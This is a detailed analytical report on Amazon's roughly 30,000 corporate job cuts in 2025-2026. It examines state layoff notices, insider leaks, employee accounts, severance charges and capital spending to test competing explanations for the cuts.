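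The pandemic explanation fits some of the later cuts badly. Amazon created its AGI organisation in 2023, after the hiring boom had ended, and cut jobs there in July 2026. Some of the organisation's staff had come from the older Alexa team, so a few may have been pandemic hires, but Amazon did not create the unit to meet pandemic demand.

Overhiring also cannot explain the timing of the layoffs. Any surplus left from 2021 already existed in 2024, when Amazon cut hundreds of jobs at a time and its total headcount grew by 31,000. The hiring of 2020 and 2021 may be one reason Amazon had office jobs it could do without, but something more recent must have led it to cut 30,000 of them in three months.

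## What layoff notices filed with US states show

Amazon has never published a list of the jobs it cut. The only official record of who was cut is the WARN notices it filed with US states, which give job titles and locations. The corporate notices with known figures cover about 7,700 of the 30,000 roles cut, or roughly a quarter.

### When an employer must file a notice

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, a 1988 federal law, requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or closure, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Amazon Lays Off Thousands Amid Boosts in AI Investments*. An employer that gives no notice can owe each worker up to 60 days of pay and benefits. Some states have stricter laws. New York requires 90 days' notice, according to Gutstein and Uddin (2025) in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*. SHRM's *NY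 Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* compares the federal thresholds with New York's.

| Law | Employers covered | Size of layoff that requires notice | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal | 100 or more employees | 50 people at one site if they are a third of its staff, or 500 people at one site | 60 days |
| California | 75 or more | 50 people at one site | 60 days |
| New Jersey | 100 or more | 50 people across the state | 90 days |
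| New York | 50 or more | 25 people at one site if they are a third of its staff, or 250 people | 90 days |
| Washington | 50 or more | 50 people | 60 days |

An employer could dismiss 499 people at once from an office of 8,000 without filing a notice under federal law, because the cut would be below both federal thresholds, 500 people and a third of the staff. Amazon's second headquarters, in Arlington, Virginia, has about 8,000 employees, and Virginia has no stricter law.

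Washington's layoff-notice law took effect in July 2025. According to The American Bazaar, an employer that has filed a notice there must also disclose any other job cuts it makes within 90 days. That is why the 84 cuts of December 2025 became public. GeekWire reported that those jobs were spread over more than 30 offices, an average of fewer than three per office, and federal law alone would probably not have required a notice. Small cuts are therefore easier to see in Washington than in most other states.

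### What a notice contains

Layoff notices filed with Washington State must include the number of people affected, their names, job titles and addresses, and details of any union, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*. The department publishes the notices without the personal details.

A letter that Amazon (2026) sent to Virginia officials about its Fresh stores follows the usual format. It gives the address of each site, the number of people affected there, the date when jobs start to end, and a table of job titles such as "Manager II, Retail Store". It does not give anyone's pay, length of service or position in the chain of command. Without the chain of command, readers of such a table for the corporate cuts cannot tell how many people a manager managed, or whether Amazon removed a whole layer of management.

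The counts in these notices, like Amazon's headline numbers, include people who later find another job inside the company. Amazon noted this possibility in the Virginia letter and, according to GeekWire, in the January corporate filing in Washington. It told Virginia that it did "not plan to provide future notices" about the closures, so the published count there would not change even if people transferred.

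### The corporate cuts by state

| State | October round | January round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington | 2,303 | 2,198 |
| California | About 1,400 to 1,500 | 1,025 |
| New York | 660 | Not known |
| New Jersey | 72 | Not known |
| Virginia | Not known | Not known |

The Washington figures are the most reliable, because several news organisations took them directly from the state's filings. Halverson reports in *Amazon lays off almost 2,200 Seattle-area employees* that the January round cut more than 1,400 jobs in Seattle and about 630 in Bellevue. Amazon had about 50,000 corporate employees in Seattle and 14,300 in Bellevue before the cuts, so Bellevue, where the company had been expanding, lost about 4.4 percent of its Amazon corporate jobs and Seattle about 2.8 percent.

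California's January total combines two figures from People Matters, 769 jobs cut in San Francisco and Silicon Valley and 256 in Southern California. The jobs were at 27 offices, and Amazon did not announce the closure of any of them, according to Briefly's *Huge Amazon layoff hits 27 California offices*, a summary of another outlet's report.

The California figure for October is less reliable. It comes from WARNTracker's *Amazon Layoffs*, an unofficial database whose California entries add up to 1,496. Irvine and San Diego each appear twice, once under the city's name and once under a street address. If the address entries are duplicates, the total falls to 1,408. The database also double-counts Washington's job cuts, listing 4,606, exactly twice the real number. Its overall total of 23,017 Amazon workers is therefore unreliable. That total also includes places such as Homestead, Florida,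 where the jobs were probably in a warehouse.

New York's 660 cuts were all in Manhattan. CoStar News' *These two Manhattan office buildings are set to bear the brunt* (2025) counted 233 at 5 Manhattan West and 182 at 424 Fifth Avenue, together almost two-thirds of the total. The New Jersey cuts, also from WARNTracker, were in Jersey City.

The Virginia letter about the Fresh stores covers no office staff. Amazon may have cut few corporate jobs in Arlington, or several hundred while staying below the federal threshold for requiring notice.

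Some larger state totals in the press combine office and store workers. The Miami Herald article reported about 2,600 layoffs for Washington in April 2026, which is the 2,198 corporate jobs plus 401 at facilities that Amazon was closing. Its figure of 4,865 for California also includes workers at Fresh stores.

The known corporate notices cover a total of about 4,500 people in the October round, or 32 percent of the 14,000, and about 3,200 in the January round, or 20 percent of the 16,000. The January figures for New York and New Jersey are missing, so the lower share is not evidence that Amazon cut more jobs abroad in that round.

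The other 22,000 or so roles fall into several groups, and nobody outside Amazon can say how large each one is. Some employees worked in India, Britain and other countries, where US notice requirements don't apply. Some worked in US offices where the cuts were too small to require a notice, and others may appear in notices from states that reporters did not examine.

Amazon cut about the same share of its corporate jobs in Washington as it did worldwide. The two rounds eliminated 4,501 jobs in the state, or 6.9 percent of the 65,000 corporate employees that Sutich reported there. The worldwide rate was 8.6 percent, based on the old count of 350,000. But GeekWire put Amazon's corporate workforce in the Seattle region at around 50,000, and the local rate would be 9 percent if that figure were used instead. These figures are too rough to show whether Amazon cut a smaller share of jobs in its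 home state than elsewhere.

### The figure of 5,200 for Washington

Mark (2026), in the Investment Watch Blog post *Amazon cuts hundreds more jobs*, wrote that Amazon's layoffs had affected more than 5,200 Washington workers since October 2025, not counting the December 2026 cuts. He linked to an article on the news site Axios. His figure almost exactly matches the sum of six state filings.

| Filing | Jobs |
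| --- | --- |
| October 2025, corporate | 2,303 |
| December 2025, corporate | 84 |
| January 2026, corporate | 2,198 |
| Early 2026, closing facilities | 401 |
| August 2026, corporate and warehouse | 121 |
| November 2026, mainly corporate | 95 |
| Total | 5,202 |

Dailyfly's *Amazon Files Notice for over 2,000 Job Cuts in Washington State* (2026) reported the filing for 401 workers separately from the corporate one, and GeekWire counted about 400 Washington workers who lost their jobs because of the Go and Fresh closures. If the 5,200 figure comes from these filings, it covers Amazon workers of all kinds.

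Without the closures, the total is 4,801. That includes some people who did not work in offices, since FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon lays off 121 employees from multiple WA locations* reported service technicians and associates on the August list. It leaves out the separate notice for 57 roles that ended in August. About 4,800 is a reasonable estimate of the corporate jobs in Washington's notices between October 2025 and November 2026.

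### Which jobs Amazon cut

Software engineers were the largest group in both rounds. In October, GeekWire counted more than 600 software development engineers among the 2,303 people on the Washington list, over a quarter of the total. Amazon was also cutting programme managers, product managers, designers and, in GeekWire's words, "a significant number of recruiters and human resources staff".

Technical jobs made up a larger share of the January list than of October's. GeekWire found that more than half of the Washington cuts were in core product and engineering teams, and that few were in legal, tax and advertising sales, where Amazon had cut jobs in October. The October round had also affected the games division. This fits Galetti's explanation that some parts of the company finished their reorganisations later than others.

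Job titles at Amazon can mislead outsiders because many people with "manager" in their title run a product or project and have no staff.

| Title | Usual work | Usually manages people? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software development engineer I, II or III | Writes and maintains software | No |
| Principal engineer or principal designer | Works as a senior specialist | No |
| Product manager | Decides what a product should do | No |
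| Programme manager | Coordinates a project across several teams | No |
| Recruiter | Finds and assesses job candidates | No |
| Software development manager | Runs a team of engineers | Yes |
| Senior manager | Runs a larger team or several teams | Yes |
| Director | Runs a group of teams | Yes |

Even the order of the words in a job title can matter. A "senior programme manager" usually coordinates projects, while a "senior manager, programme management" usually runs a team of people who do.

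CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* reports that the January list included hundreds of jobs across the three grades of software development engineer, as well as jobs in product and programme management. Amazon also cut software development managers, senior managers in software and data engineering, and directors of finance, research science and design. Dozens of assistants lost their jobs too.

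### Whether the titles fit the aim of removing layers

GeekWire saw support for Amazon's explanation in the January list, which included many people titled "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" in software and product teams. Those jobs probably did involve managing people. GeekWire also thought the senior and principal roles on the October list fitted Amazon's drive against bureaucracy. That is less convincing, because a principal engineer usually manages nobody, so cutting the job does not remove a layer of management.

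The layoffs of 600 engineers show that Amazon was not cutting only managers. They do not show whether managers were the main target, because a technology company employs so many engineers that almost any broad layoff will include hundreds of them. Judging that requires knowing whether Amazon cut engineers at a higher or lower rate than other employees.

The October round cut about 3.5 percent of Amazon's corporate jobs in Washington. Whether software engineers lost jobs at a higher rate than other office staff depends on their share of the workforce, which Amazon does not publish. If engineers made up 40 percent of the 65,000 corporate employees there, the round cut 2.3 percent of them, a lower rate than for other staff. If they made up 15 percent, it cut 6.2 percent of them, a higher rate than for other staff. The rates would be equal if engineers made up about 26 percent.

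Counts of managers have the same problem. Asianet Newsable's *Amazon layoffs hit engineers hardest in Washington, filing reveals* put the number of managers on the October list at over 500, or about 22 percent. If each manager at a company has five direct reports, about 20 percent of employees are managers, so a 22 percent share of the layoffs would be nearly proportional. If each has eight, only 12.5 percent are managers, and a 22 percent share would mean that Amazon had singled them out.

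That comparison assumes that all 500 managed people. If half of them were product or programme managers, people managers would make up only 11 percent of the cuts, less than their share of the workforce in either case. The full lists of titles would allow a better count, but a fair test would also need the number of managers Amazon had before the cuts.

The recruiter layoffs are easier to interpret, since Sutich reported that Amazon had slowed its hiring in August 2025. The slowdown does not favour any one of the four explanations. Amazon might have planned to hire less because it had overhired, because it expected AI to do more of the work, or because it wanted to save money for data centres.

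Some journalists have also blamed AI because many of the employees laid off were engineers. Asianet Newsable, citing The Times of India, linked the cuts to the growing use of AI in coding. That is possible, since AI tools were already useful for programming, but it is inferred from a list of job titles. Amazon would also have cut many engineers if it had cancelled software projects.

### New York's question about automation

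New York is the only state that asks employers directly about automation. Since March 2025, its layoff notice form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and employers that tick it must name the technology. Amazon did not tick it, and neither did the banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

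Amazon's answer is consistent with Jassy's statement to investors in October 2025 that the cuts were not really driven by AI. It would be stronger evidence if other companies had answered yes, but none of the more than 160 companies that had filed notices by May 2026 had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Either automation caused none of those layoffs, or companies that replace workers with software leave the box blank. If they leave it blank, Amazon's answer doesn't show whether automation caused its layoffs.

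Companies have motives not to report AI as a cause of layoffs. Before New York added the question to its form, Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned that employers were reluctant to disclose this. Employers may also doubt that they have to answer. Gutstein and Uddin describe the checkbox as mandatory, but National Law Review points out that the state never changed the underlying law. The question is also unclear, so employers may wonder whether AI has to be the only cause or just one of several.

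Even an honest answer could not confirm or rule out two of the possible links to AI. Amazon could have cut a job because it expected AI to do the work in a year or two, or because it wanted to spend the salary on data centres. In either case, automation would not yet have replaced the employee when Amazon filed the notice, so the company could reasonably have left the box blank. The answer also covers only New York, which accounted for 660 of the 14,000 jobs cut in the October round.

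A bill in the state legislature would go further by requiring employers to give notice when AI causes job cuts "in whole or in substantial part", describe the tasks they are automating and name the system's supplier. Wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day. The penalty would make a false answer riskier, but the bill would still not cover jobs that a company cuts to pay for AI infrastructure.

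### Effects on the Seattle area

Amazon's cuts came during a broader decline in technology jobs around Seattle. The research company Revelio Labs estimated that more than 11,000 technology workers in Washington lost their jobs between May 2025 and April 2026, more than in any other state except California (Nickelsburg, 2026, *Washington state tech layoffs second highest in nation*). Amazon's notices over that period listed 4,585 corporate jobs, which would be about 40 percent of Revelio's total if it counted people when they received notice. Microsoft cut more than 3,200 jobs in the state during 2025.

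The Seattle area lost 12,900 jobs across all industries in 2025, its first annual decline since 2009, according to Puget Sound Regional Council figures that GeekWire reported. In January 2026, Nickelsburg reported that unemployment in the metropolitan area was 5.1 percent and attributed it to technology layoffs.

Amazon's two large rounds of layoffs can explain little of either figure, because the first people on the October list were due to leave the payroll on 26 January 2026, and those on the January list from 28 April. Most of the direct effect on employment therefore came later. It was also modest, since the 4,501 jobs equal about 0.2 percent of the region's more than two million workers.

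The local effect is larger than that percentage suggests because the jobs paid well. Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025) says spending by Amazon's office staff supports housing, shops and restaurants downtown, and the city's payroll tax depends on a few large companies. Jon Scholes, president of the Downtown Seattle Association, said the industry's growth had helped pay for city investments in housing and public safety. Office landlords were already struggling with record vacancy rates when the January round began.

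## Leaks, insider reports and employees' accounts

Reporters learned of both large rounds before Amazon announced them, and their sources gave an accurate total three months early. Insiders' claims about Amazon's reasons are harder to check. Most of the evidence on morale and workload comes from employees who chose to speak, so it may not represent office staff as a whole.

### The forecast of 30,000 cuts

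In *Amazon is planning a new wave of layoffs, sources say* (2025), Del Rey reported on 14 October that Amazon was preparing to cut up to 15 percent of its human resources staff. The division had more than 10,000 employees, so 15 percent would be at least 1,500 people. Del Rey's sources also expected cuts elsewhere, but he could not find out how many.

On 27 October, Reuters reported that Amazon planned to cut up to 30,000 corporate jobs, starting the next day. The report cited three people familiar with the matter and ran in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *Amazon targets as many as 30,000 corporate job cuts, sources say*. Amazon declined to comment on either story.

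The next day Amazon announced 14,000 cuts, less than half the reported number, so the forecast looked too high. But on 23 January 2026 Reuters reported that a second round of about the same size was coming the following week. The report, *Amazon plans thousands more corporate job cuts next week, say sources* (copy on LexisNexis), described the round as part of a broader goal of cutting some 30,000 workers. Amazon announced about 16,000 cuts on 28 January, which brought the total to about 30,000.

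Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is good evidence that somebody at Amazon was working with a figure of about 30,000 before the October round, although Amazon may not yet have chosen the individual jobs. Galetti's explanation that some teams finished reorganising later is consistent with this, because senior executives could have set a total first and left each team to decide which roles to cut.

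The figure of 30,000 job cuts may also have been a maximum. The sources told Reuters in October that the number could change with Amazon's financial priorities, so executives might have stopped at 20,000 if circumstances had changed. Even if it was a maximum, Amazon was already considering the second round in October, so anything that happened between November and January, such as the release of a better AI model, could at most have influenced whether the company went ahead with it.

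### The reasons insiders gave

Reuters wrote that Amazon was cutting expenses and compensating for overhiring during the pandemic, and attributed the sentence to its three sources. The pandemic explanation in later press accounts may therefore have come from insiders rather than from Galetti's memos. However, the sources may have supplied only the number of job cuts, not the reason for them.

Two of the sources said the layoff was also this large because too few people had resigned after Amazon required office staff to come in five days a week. Amazon was telling some employees who did not comply, including people who lived far from an office, that they had resigned and would get no severance pay.

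If those two sources were right, Amazon wanted a smaller workforce and had hoped resignations would account for part of the reduction. That fits a plan to save money or correct overhiring better than a plan to remove management layers, because a company can't control which employees resign over an office rule. It also conflicts with Jassy's statement three days later that the cuts were not really financially driven.

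In the Reuters story, the suggestion that AI had taken over the work came from an outside analyst, Sky Canaves of the research firm eMarketer, who thought Amazon was "likely realizing enough AI-driven productivity gains" to support a large cut. None of the insiders in the story said AI had done so.

The 30,000 figure was accurate, which supports the sources' account of the plan more than their account of the motive. An employee who helps prepare layoffs might see the total in a planning document without knowing why senior executives chose it. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether they attended the meetings where Amazon made the decision, or whether all three saw the same document.

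### Project Dawn

On the evening of 27 January, some AWS employees received an email about layoffs that Amazon had not yet announced. It bore the name of Colleen Aubrey, a senior vice president at AWS, and came with an invitation to a meeting the next morning. Briefly's *Some Amazon employees get 'Project Dawn' calendar invitation discussing upcoming job cuts*, a summary of a Business Insider report, gives the meeting time as 5 a.m. Pacific.

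Amazon told staff in the email that it had finished notifying affected colleagues in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica. That was untrue when the email went out, according to Allwork.Space's *Amazon Flubs Wednesday Layoff With Errant Internal Email To AWS Staff* (2026), which carried Reuters' account. The email also referred to a post by Galetti that Amazon had not yet published. Employees said in Slack messages seen by Reuters that Amazon cancelled the meeting almost at once. The company did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

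Bloomberg's *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026) reports that the meeting was titled "Project Dawn". Reuters understood this as Amazon's name for the layoffs, while GeekWire, citing Business Insider, called it an internal efficiency initiative. Such an initiative could include other ways of saving money, but none of these accounts describes any.

Aubrey's email presented the cuts as part of a year-old drive for fewer layers, more ownership and less bureaucracy, according to Briefly. Galetti gave the same three aims in the memo she published the next morning. The email is a genuine internal document, but Amazon had prepared it for a large group of employees, and it reveals no more about the company's motives than the public memo.

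### The units insiders named

Galetti did not list the affected units in either memo. The table compares what insiders told reporters before each round with evidence from Amazon itself.

| Unit | Named before the October round | Named before the January round | Evidence from Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human resources | Yes | Yes | Recruiters and HR staff in the October notice to Washington state |
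| AWS | Yes | Yes | Aubrey's email, for January |
| Video games | Yes | No | An executive's memo, for October |
| Retail | Yes | Yes | No unit-level confirmation in the memos |
| Devices and services | Yes | No | No unit-level confirmation in the memos |
| Operations and logistics | Yes | No | No unit-level confirmation in the memos |
| Payments | Yes | No | No unit-level confirmation in the memos |
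| Prime Video | No | Yes | No unit-level confirmation in the memos |

Bloomberg's *Amazon Plans to Cut Corporate Jobs Across Core Departments* (2025) is the source for the payments and games units, and it also named logistics and cloud computing. A "No" means only that these reports did not name the unit. Prime Video employees, for example, did report losing jobs in October.

The games cuts are the most clearly confirmed. Steve Boom, the vice president in charge of games, wrote in a memo quoted by GeekWire that there would be "significant role reductions" at studios in Irvine and San Diego and in the publishing teams. Amazon was halting much of its own big-budget game development, especially of massively multiplayer online games. Those job losses resulted from a decision to make fewer games, rather than from removing managers or giving work to AI.

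Amazon more readily named the affected units in some of the smaller cuts that followed, such as those in its AGI organisation (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*).

### Leaked figures on managers

Internal data obtained by Business Insider seemed to strongly support Amazon's explanation that it was cutting layers of management. According to GeekWire's summary, managers in grades L5 to L7 held more than 78 percent of the roles eliminated in October. In the US data, more than 80 percent of the affected employees worked in the retail business, a broad category that included human resources and logistics.

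The 78 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the Washington notice, where only about 500 of 2,303 people had "manager" in their titles. If managers held 78 percent of the 14,000 roles cut, they would have to make up about 89 percent of the cuts outside Washington.

More likely, the data counted everyone in grades L5 to L7, or covered only part of the company. Not everyone in those grades manages other people. One person who posted on Reddit about losing their job in October was an L6 software development engineer. If the figure counts everyone in those grades, it shows that most of the cuts fell on mid-level staff, but not how many of them were managers.

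### How employees described the dismissals

Many employees complained that the process was abrupt. Some wrote on Reddit that they lost access to their laptops before they could save records of their work, GeekWire reported. One worried about having to leave the country if no new employer sponsored a visa within 90 days. Business Insider interviewed six people who lost their jobs in October, including a single parent who had moved to Seattle that June because of the office attendance rule, according to Briefly's *6 laid-off Amazon workers share how they got the bad news*.

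The L6 engineer had received a high rating in a recent performance review. One case proves little, but it is consistent with the account of Del Rey's sources, who said managers were discussing these cuts differently from "unregretted attrition", Amazon's target for the share of staff it is content to lose.

After the January round, some employees reported that Amazon had eliminated entire teams, according to Storyboard18. Eliminating a team removes its manager along with everyone else, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of management layers above the remaining employees. The reports are more consistent with Amazon dropping or combining projects than with it removing layers.

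### The open letter on AI

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff advocacy group, began gathering signatures for an open letter in October 2025 and published it in late November. More than 1,000 employees had signed by then, and GeekWire put the number at more than 1,200 in January. The group published the signatories' job titles but not their names, according to HR Grapevine's *'Staggering damage'* (2025).

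Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Let’s Bring AI Hype Back Down To Earth* makes three demands:

- Amazon should power all its data centres with additional, local renewable energy, stop building custom AI tools that help oil and gas companies drill, and publish a detailed climate plan.
- Working groups of employees who are not managers should have a say in how teams use AI, and in "how or if AI-related layoffs or headcount freezes are implemented".
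- Amazon should not supply AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

The letter also accuses Amazon of forcing employees to use AI while "investing in a future where it's easier to discard us". It cites Jassy's forecast of a smaller workforce as evidence but gives no example of an employee whose job AI had taken over.

The signatories ranged from Whole Foods cashiers to IT support technicians, according to Fortune (2025). The 1,200 who signed were fewer than one in 1,000 Amazon employees, and would have been about one in 290 corporate employees even if they had all worked in offices. At least that many employees agreed with the letter, and others may have shared its views but never seen it, or feared being identified.

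Two members of the group later spoke under their own names. In June 2026 Patrick Schloesser, an AWS software engineer, told a Seattle council committee that Amazon was spending $200 billion on capital projects after laying off 30,000 people. He concluded that large technology companies were "desperate to build as much compute capacity" as possible, according to *‘Big Tech is desperate’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Liesl Wigand, a senior software engineer, argued for local control over data centres.

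Schloesser introduced the spending figure with "It's been reported", so his testimony is not an insider's evidence that Amazon cut jobs to pay for data centres. Amazon spokesperson Margaret Callahan responded that the company respected "our colleagues' right to voice their opinions". Amazon also said it had no plans to build data centres within Seattle.

### Morale

After the January round, the same staff group said the layoffs had damaged morale and quoted anonymous employees who no longer saw a long-term future at Amazon. Amazon says its internal ratings of employees' mood have been consistent for eight years, according to *The morale of tech workers is plunging as layoffs mount* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

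Amazon did not publish the ratings. It has a daily staff survey called Connections, but Fortune (2024) reported that employees do not always answer it candidly. If the ratings cover warehouses as well as offices, they could also hide a decline among office staff, who are only about 22 percent of the workforce. A ten-point fall among office staff would lower the company-wide average by about two points if nobody else's answers changed.

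The New York Times article drew on Blind, a site where employees verify their employer and then post anonymously. The number of Amazon employees using it more than doubled after the end of 2021. The increase may reflect anxiety about layoffs or the site's growth. The article's figures from Blind on how often people post about job insecurity were for Meta and Microsoft, not Amazon.

There appears to have been no public survey of a representative sample of Amazon's office staff, or of those it dismissed, since the cuts began. In an earlier staff-run survey, in September 2024, respondents gave the five-day office rule an average of 1.4 out of 5, but the survey had circulated in a Slack channel for supporters of remote work, and Fortune (2024) warned that this could skew the result.

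If half of all employees opposed a policy, and opponents were nine times as likely as supporters to answer a survey about it, opponents would make up 90 percent of the respondents. The same problem affects open letters and posts on Reddit or Blind, where people with a grievance have more reason to take part.

### AI tools and workload

The open letter complained of higher output targets, shorter deadlines and orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes. Twelve current and former employees gave Business Insider a more mixed account, according to Shopifreaks' *Business Insider interviewed 12 Amazon employees* (2026). Andrew Z. Chen, a software engineer, could no longer imagine a workday without AI tools. A former product manager thought people had adopted them more from "fear of irrelevance" than excitement.

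Pressure to use AI can make it look more useful than it is. In May 2026 some employees said colleagues were giving unnecessary tasks to MeshClaw, an internal tool, to raise their recorded use of AI, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). MeshClaw lets staff create agents that work across their office software. Amazon had begun to deploy it widely only weeks earlier, so it cannot have replaced the people who lost their jobs in October or January.

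Amazon's retail engineers were also dealing with a series of outages. A briefing note seen by the Financial Times listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026) concluded that Amazon needed more human involvement as a result. The new sign-off rule gave senior engineers more work and added an approval step when the company was trying to remove such steps. The note does not establish that the layoffs caused the outages.

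## What the accounts show

Amazon's financial reports give the cost of the layoffs but not the savings. If each of the 30,000 roles cost the company $250,000 a year, the cuts would save about $7.5 billion a year. That is less than 4 percent of the $220 billion Amazon plans to spend in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, though the savings could offset a larger share of that spending's effect on profits.

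### Severance and impairment charges

In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon (2025) recorded $1.8 billion of estimated severance costs, "primarily related to planned role eliminations". In the fourth quarter, it recorded another $730 million of severance and $610 million of impairments, mainly on physical stores. Both quarters also included large legal or tax settlements unrelated to the layoffs.

| $ billion | Third quarter 2025 | Fourth quarter 2025 |
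| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating income as reported | 17.4 | 25.0 |
| Severance | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| Impairments | Not listed as a special charge | 0.61 |
| Legal and tax settlements | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Operating income without these charges | 21.7 | 27.4 |

Amazon (2026) reported $2.7 billion in severance costs for 2025 in its annual report. The two quarterly charges total $2.53 billion, which leaves roughly $170 million for the first half of the year, before either large round of layoffs.

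According to a note in the same report, Amazon recorded the severance mainly under technology and infrastructure, fulfilment, and sales and marketing. The note does not list general and administrative expenses, which include the payroll of central corporate functions. Most of the severance money therefore probably went to people who built products, supported warehouses and customer service, or worked in sales and marketing. That fits the large number of engineers in the Washington notices, but it does not show how many of the recipients were managers.

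An impairment reduces the recorded value of an asset, whereas severance is paid in cash. If a store is recorded at $10 million and Amazon decides that its equipment and lease are now worth $3 million, the company records a loss of $7 million. No cash leaves the company at that point, because Amazon spent the money when it fitted out the store. The $610 million write-down of the shops therefore did not free that sum for data centres. Closing the shops saves Amazon money only if they would have continued to lose money.

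Amazon's $610 million impairment charge in the fourth quarter of 2025 works out to about $8.5 million for each of the 72 Fresh and Go stores. The true average may be lower, because the charge also covered some other assets. Impairments for all of 2025 came to $1.3 billion, so Amazon had written down about $690 million of assets before the fourth quarter.

Amazon named no further severance charge when it explained its operating income for the first three quarters of 2026. Its first-quarter report, which covered the period when it announced the January layoffs, also listed no specific charge for severance or store impairments in the accounting policies note (Amazon, 2026). The most likely reason is that Amazon had already recorded most of the cost in 2025.

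Amazon would not have needed to mention the smaller cuts later in 2026 separately. At $129,000 a role, the average for the October round, 1,000 job cuts would cost $129 million, less than 0.5 percent of Amazon's operating income in the third quarter of 2026.

### When a company must record these costs

Under US accounting rules, a company that has a standing severance policy, or regularly pays severance on similar terms, must record the cost once payment is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. A company that offers special terms for a single layoff generally can't record the cost until it has told employees what they will receive.

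Amazon recorded the cost of the October round in the third quarter of 2025, which ended on 30 September, four weeks before it told employees. It therefore presumably applied the rule for standing arrangements. If so, it must have considered the job cuts probable by the end of September, two weeks before Del Rey reported that layoffs were coming.

The fourth quarter ended on 31 December, again four weeks before the announcement. If the $730 million was for the January round, Amazon already considered those cuts probable at the end of the year. Companies can improve an estimate while they finish their accounts in the weeks after a quarter ends. But if Amazon had first decided on the cuts in January, the cost would have belonged in the first quarter of 2026.

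Given this timing, nothing that happened in January 2026 can have prompted the second round, although executives could still have changed its size. The charge also fits Galetti's account that some teams took longer to finish reorganising, since a company can estimate the cost of a layoff before it has decided on every role to cut.

Under the rule for impairments, a company must check a store's recorded value when it thinks it will probably close the store early, or when the store's results suggest that it won't earn back its cost. Amazon therefore had serious doubts about some of its stores by 31 December, four weeks before it announced the closures.

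### The cost per role

Dividing each charge by the number of roles in the round that followed gives very different results.

| Severance charge | Roles cut | Average per role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.8 billion, third quarter | 14,000 in the October round | $129,000 |
| $730 million, fourth quarter | 16,000 in the January round | $46,000 |
| $2.53 billion, both quarters | 30,000 | $84,000 |

The January round was larger but appears to have cost less than half as much. Amazon offered nearly the same terms both times, so an almost threefold difference in cost per person is surprising.

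One possible explanation is that the $1.8 billion covered more than the October round. If the average cost per role was $84,000 in both rounds, the charge would have covered about 21,400 job cuts, 7,400 more than Amazon announced in October. By the end of September, the company would then already have expected part of the second round. That is consistent with Reuters' October report of a plan to cut up to 30,000 jobs.

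There are other explanations. The people cut in January may have worked at Amazon for less time, or more of them may have worked in countries where severance is lower. Amazon may also have set aside too much in September. For example, if 2,000 of the people in the October round had found other jobs at the company, it could have released about $257 million of the first charge, reducing the severance cost it reported for the fourth quarter.

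The averages do not show what a typical employee received. The charges may include payroll taxes, health insurance and pay for the period when employees no longer had to work. They may also cover some people outside the two corporate rounds, such as store workers, because Amazon said only that the costs were "primarily" for planned role eliminations.

Amazon's October results also included a forecast for the next quarter that assumed no further restructurings. Amazon used nearly identical wording in its forecasts of February, April and July 2026, so the assumption is a standard condition and little evidence of whether executives were planning a second round of layoffs.

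### What the cuts might save

Amazon's results do not include a savings figure, so any estimate depends on an assumption about the cost of each role. That cost includes salary, shares, health insurance, payroll taxes and office space. The table estimates the savings at three assumed costs per role and compares each estimate with Amazon's original and revised plans for capital spending in 2026.

| Assumed yearly cost per role | Savings from 30,000 roles | Share of $200 billion | Share of $220 billion |
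| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $150,000 | $4.5 billion | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| $250,000 | $7.5 billion | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| $350,000 | $10.5 billion | 5.3% | 4.8% |

At the middle figure, a full year of savings would cover about 12 days of capital spending. At the same cost per employee, dismissing all 350,000 of Amazon's corporate employees would save $87.5 billion a year, or 40 percent of the capital spending planned for 2026.

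The savings in cash would be smaller, because Amazon pays its employees partly in shares. It recorded an expense of $19.5 billion for stock-based pay in 2025. If nearly all of that went to 350,000 office employees, the average was about $56,000 each. For 30,000 people this comes to $1.7 billion, so about $5.8 billion of the $7.5 billion in yearly savings would be cash.

Amazon also could not save the full annual amount in 2026, because the two groups began to leave the payroll only in late January and late April. Adjusted for those dates, the $7.5 billion becomes about $6 billion for 2026, before up to $2.5 billion in severance. The severance looks small beyond that first year, since about four months of full savings would cover it.

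All these estimates assume that Amazon did not refill the roles or create others. Galetti said the company would keep hiring in important areas, so the real reduction in payroll may be much smaller.

### Rising profits and falling free cash flow

Amazon was profitable when it announced the October layoffs, but its free cash flow, the cash from operations that remains after capital spending, had fallen from $47.7 billion to $14.8 billion in a year. Free cash flow became negative in 2026.

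| Quarter | Operating income | Operating margin | Capital spending, previous 12 months | Free cash flow, previous 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | $17.4 billion | 11.0% | $65.0 billion | $47.7 billion |
| Third quarter 2025 | $17.4 billion | 9.7% | $115.9 billion | $14.8 billion |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $25.0 billion | 11.7% | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| First quarter 2026 | $23.9 billion | 13.1% | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
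| Second quarter 2026 | $27.5 billion | 13.7% | $169.0 billion | −$7.6 billion |
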